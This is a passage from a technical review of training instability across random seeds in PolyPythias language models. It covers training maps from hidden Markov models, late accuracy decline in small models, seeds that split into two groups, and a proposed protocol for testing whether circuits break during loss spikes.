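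One could also look for unstable runs by measuring how far each seed's predictions are from the others', but the normal distance changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The seeds' predictions became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, when the models were mostly learning how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, and slowly moved closer again after that, except in the smallest models. A distance that would be unusual at step 256 could be normal at step 2,000, so a run should be compared with other seeds of its size at the same step.

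### Training maps

Accuracy and loss show that a run went wrong but not what changed in its weights. To study those changes, van der Wal and colleagues used training maps, which reduce each run to a sequence of a few states.

1. At every checkpoint, they calculate 14 statistics of the weights and biases. These include two measures of overall size (the L1 and L2 norms), their ratio, means, medians and variances, and statistics of the weight matrices' singular values.
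2. They standardize each statistic across the seeds of one model size.
3. They fit a hidden Markov model with five states. This assumes that a run is in one of the five states at each checkpoint, that each state tends to produce certain values of the statistics, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitting procedure estimates the typical values and the chances from the data.
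4. They assign each checkpoint to a state and draw the moves between states as a map.

They chose five states because a standard criterion for balancing fit against complexity rated that number as close to the best for every size.

The stable 410M runs pass through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. Seeds 3 and 4 enter state 2 too early and never move from there to state 3. Instead, they go to state 4 and then back to state 0 or 1. Van der Wal and colleagues call these returns to an earlier state "forks" and found them in no other run.

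The statistics that change most at each move give some idea of what happens in the weights. The changes below are in standardized units.

| Move | Which runs | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Stable only | Weight variance −0.50, median bias −0.44, L2 norm −0.42 |
| 2 to 4 | Outliers only | Variance of biases +1.79, variance of singular values +1.71, largest singular value +1.41 |
| 4 to 0 | Outliers only | Variance of singular values −2.99, L1/L2 ratio +2.76, variance of biases −2.43 |
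| 4 to 1 | Outliers only | Variance of singular values −2.21, L1/L2 ratio +2.20, largest singular value −1.94 |

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. When the variance of these values rises, a few directions come to dominate. In the outlier runs, the variance rises and then collapses, and accuracy drops sharply when it collapses.

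Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to a degeneration that Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in smaller Pythia models in *Why do small language models underperform?*, but the resemblance is loose. The order is reversed in the smaller models, where the singular values of the output matrix, which produces the logits, first become nearly equal and then one suddenly grows much larger than the rest. The measurements also differ, since Godey and colleagues examined only the output matrix, while the training maps use averages over the model's weights.

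It is also hard to tell from weight statistics alone whether a circuit has changed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer in which ablating either of two heads has almost no effect, although their value and output weights are about as large as those of working heads. The weights of such unused heads also differ between seeds, because training does nothing to make them agree. Even in a normal run, weights change much more than behaviour does. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia-410M from step 120,000 to step 130,000 and found that the squared distance the weights moved grew slightly faster than the number of steps. The divergence in predictions grew only as the number of steps to the power of 0.15, so ten times as many steps would increase it by a factor of about 1.4.

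Even the stable 410M seeds varied in when they left state 0, with a mean of step 18,000 and a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. No run can leave before step 0, so a spread this wide means that at least one seed left at around step 40,000 or later. These figures already exclude the outliers, although Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variability at 410M to them. The late seed had normal final accuracy, so an unusual training map doesn't always mean a bad result. It would be worth checking whether its induction heads also formed late.

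### How well the maps predict final performance

To test whether the maps predict accuracy, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state. They then used the five counts in a linear regression to predict the run's average standardized accuracy at the end of training.

| Model size | R² |
|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 |
| 31M | 0.64 |
| 70M | 0.41 |
| 160M | 0.03 |
| 410M | 0.99 |

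These R² values are inflated because each regression has only ten seeds. The five counts always add up to 154, which leaves four free predictors, and four random predictors would give an average R² of 4/9, or about 0.44. The 70M result is therefore about what chance would produce. Van der Wal and colleagues regard only the 410M map as predictive.

Almost all the variation in the 410M predictions comes from differences among seed 4, seed 3 and the other eight seeds as a group. The map therefore identifies the two outliers very well but is little help in predicting which of the stable seeds will do best.

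Maps from most of the smaller models also work on the 410M runs. When van der Wal and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model on 31M, 70M or 160M runs and used it to assign states to the 410M checkpoints, the R² was 0.96 or 0.97. When they fitted it on 14M runs, the R² was only 0.18. The high values suggest that the statistics that mark the outliers have a similar meaning at several sizes, though the regression used the accuracies of the 410M runs.

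The outliers' maps depart from the normal path long before their accuracy falls, but the method cannot yet give early warning of a bad run. It needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make reliable predictions, so using it to stop a bad run would have saved at most 16% of the compute. This matters less for a circuit study, because the runs are already complete and the maps can help to choose which checkpoints to examine.

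### Late decline in the smaller models

Accuracy can fall late in training even in normal small Pythia runs, so a late fall doesn't make a run an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Godey and colleagues call this saturation. They compared the best and final checkpoints of the original Pythia-160M.

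| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC (Easy) accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| StoryCloze accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |

Godey and colleagues attribute the late rise in loss in small models to the output matrix. A model's logits can vary in only as many independent directions as its hidden dimension (the length of its residual stream vector), although the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. In their experiments, predictions became noticeably worse when they limited the logits to fewer than about 1,000 directions, even with good representations from a larger model. Pythia-160M has a hidden dimension of 768 and Pythia-410M has 1,024. They also found a late rise in loss at 410M, but not the last-layer degeneration they saw in smaller models, so the output matrix may not explain the whole decline.

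Comparing each run with other seeds at the same checkpoint controls for a decline that they all share, but not for differences in when seeds decline. A 160M run that declines 10,000 steps before the others will look like an outlier for a while, even if it ends up at the same accuracy.

The decline also complicates IOI results at 160M, the size with the most evidence. If the output matrix causes the decline, the name-mover heads could still attend to the right name but affect the logits less. A seed study should therefore score the circuit at each run's best checkpoint as well as its last. If attention patterns stay the same but the logit difference falls, the output matrix is a more likely cause than the circuit's earlier heads.

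### Seeds that split into two normal groups

Large differences between seeds don't always indicate instability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the seeds formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

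Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language. They trained 80 seeds of a six-layer model to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different grammar rules. On new sentences that distinguish the rules, most seeds were right every time and some were wrong every time. The seeds that were always wrong had learned a consistent rule that is wrong for English.

The training loss may not show which group a seed belongs to. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, to random values 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions in the mix, some models learned to answer in the required format and others almost never used it. The distribution of loss across seeds had a single smooth peak for the training text but not for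 the questions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with the dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak.

Ten seeds are too few for that test to be much use, and accuracy alone can't distinguish two outliers from a small but normal group. If a fifth of all seeds belong to the smaller group, a sample of ten will contain exactly two of them about 30% of the time, and the median rule would flag both. Loss spikes and forks are the main reason to treat seeds 3 and 4 of 410M as unstable rather than as members of a second group.

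The same applies to circuits. If a few 160M seeds used duplicate-token heads for IOI and had ordinary loss curves, they would be a normal variant, and a study should include them.

### What is known about circuits in the outliers

No published study appears to have measured induction heads or the IOI circuit separately in seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that future work use PolyPythias to look for links between training maps and how circuits form.

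The closest evidence is Trott's finding that previous-token heads began to form around step 1,000 at every model size. His nine 410M runs must include at least one of the outliers and probably both. This suggests that these heads, which are the first part of the induction circuit, formed at the usual time in the outliers, although he doesn't report their curves separately. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their 410M measurements of in-context learning, but they too report only averages.

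The stable 410M runs move from state 2 to state 3 at around step 73,000, but the outliers do not. In the original 410M model, the main IOI roles appeared much earlier, by about step 4,000. The outliers' accuracy also fell suddenly, so they must have had some ability before the drop. This suggests that their circuits probably formed normally and were later damaged, rather than never forming. The trouble may have begun well before step 73,000, because the outliers entered state 2 early.

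### Scoring the circuits before, during and after a spike

The released checkpoints are enough to test this directly.

1. Take the start and end of each spike from the training logs. Choose several checkpoints before it, every checkpoint during it, several after it and the final one. Include steps 1,000 to 4,000, when the circuits normally form.
2. Score every head for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens.
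3. Measure the IOI logit difference, then run the role tests and path patching from scratch.
4. Do the same at the same steps in the eight stable seeds.
5. For each role, record the total score as well as which heads have it. This shows whether the same heads recover.

| Result | Before the spike | During and after the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Never formed | Scores are far below those of stable seeds | Scores stay low |
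| Formed and damaged | Scores are normal | Scores fall and don't recover |
| Recovered in place | Scores are normal | Scores fall, then the same heads recover |
| Rebuilt elsewhere | Scores are normal | Scores fall, then other heads take over the role |
| Unaffected | Scores are normal | Scores stay normal |

If a circuit never formed, the spike can't have caused its absence. The next step is to examine the early weights and batches, and to check whether the run was already unusual before the first visible spike. A low score just before the spike doesn't prove that the circuit never formed, because it could have formed early and decayed, so the test needs the checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 4,000.

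If the circuit formed but was then damaged and didn't recover, the next step is to find out which part failed. An induction head can lose its prefix matching because its own weights changed or because the previous-token head no longer writes the information it uses. One could copy the induction head's pre-spike weights into the post-spike model. If the prefix-matching score recovers, the head itself was probably damaged. If it doesn't, the head's inputs may have changed, and the previous-token heads should be tested the same way.

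Recovery in the same heads would suggest that the spike disrupted the circuit without erasing it. Recovery in other heads would be better evidence that training favours the role rather than particular heads. However, heads also take over roles from one another in normal training, so the outliers need to be compared with the stable seeds. Suppose the leading name-mover changes during the spikes in both outliers, and over the same period in one of the eight stable seeds. If instability made no difference, the chance that both outliers would be among the three runs with a change would be 3 in 45, or about 7%. If no stable seed changed, it would be 1 in 45, or about 2%. Two unstable runs can therefore provide a useful example, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

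If the circuits are unaffected, the loss of accuracy must come from something else, such as the MLPs. Poor performance on general tests would then be an unreliable guide to whether a particular circuit is intact.

The IOI logit difference can shrink during a spike even when the circuit still works, because the model may have become less certain about all its predictions. Attention scores and the share of the effect that comes from each role would help to distinguish this from a broken circuit. Even if a circuit breaks at the same checkpoint as a spike, an earlier change in the weights could have caused both. Testing whether the spike broke the circuit would require restarting training from before the spike with different batches or a lower learning rate, along with a control that restarts without either change.

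### Whether to pool outliers with typical seeds

Whether to include the outliers depends on the question. If we want to know how often a 410M training run ends with an IOI circuit, we should include all ten runs, because instability is a possible outcome of training. If we want to know whether normal training reliably produces the circuit, we should include only the eight stable runs.

Excluding outliers can change the result substantially. If all eight stable runs had S-inhibition heads and the two outliers did not, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs without these heads would be 31% for stable runs and 51% for all runs.

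Averages are particularly misleading when they mix stable and unstable runs. If the final logit difference is 3.0 in eight runs and 0.5 in two, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.0. A reader given only those two figures would think that seeds commonly differ by about one point, when eight have the same value and two have lost most of the effect. Reporting each run separately avoids this and takes only ten numbers.

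Researchers should use a run's loss curve and weights to decide whether to exclude it, and they should decide before looking at its circuits. Otherwise they could drop any seed whose circuit differs and then conclude that circuits are stable. Measurements from before the instability can still be used. If an outlier's loss and weight statistics are still normal at step 4,000, its induction onset is as informative as any other seed's.

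Kishino and colleagues left out both outliers. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every size, so 4 of the 10 pairs in their 410M comparison include seed 3. Their finding that larger models reconverge faster probably still holds, because an unstable seed would tend to make the 410M runs look less alike.
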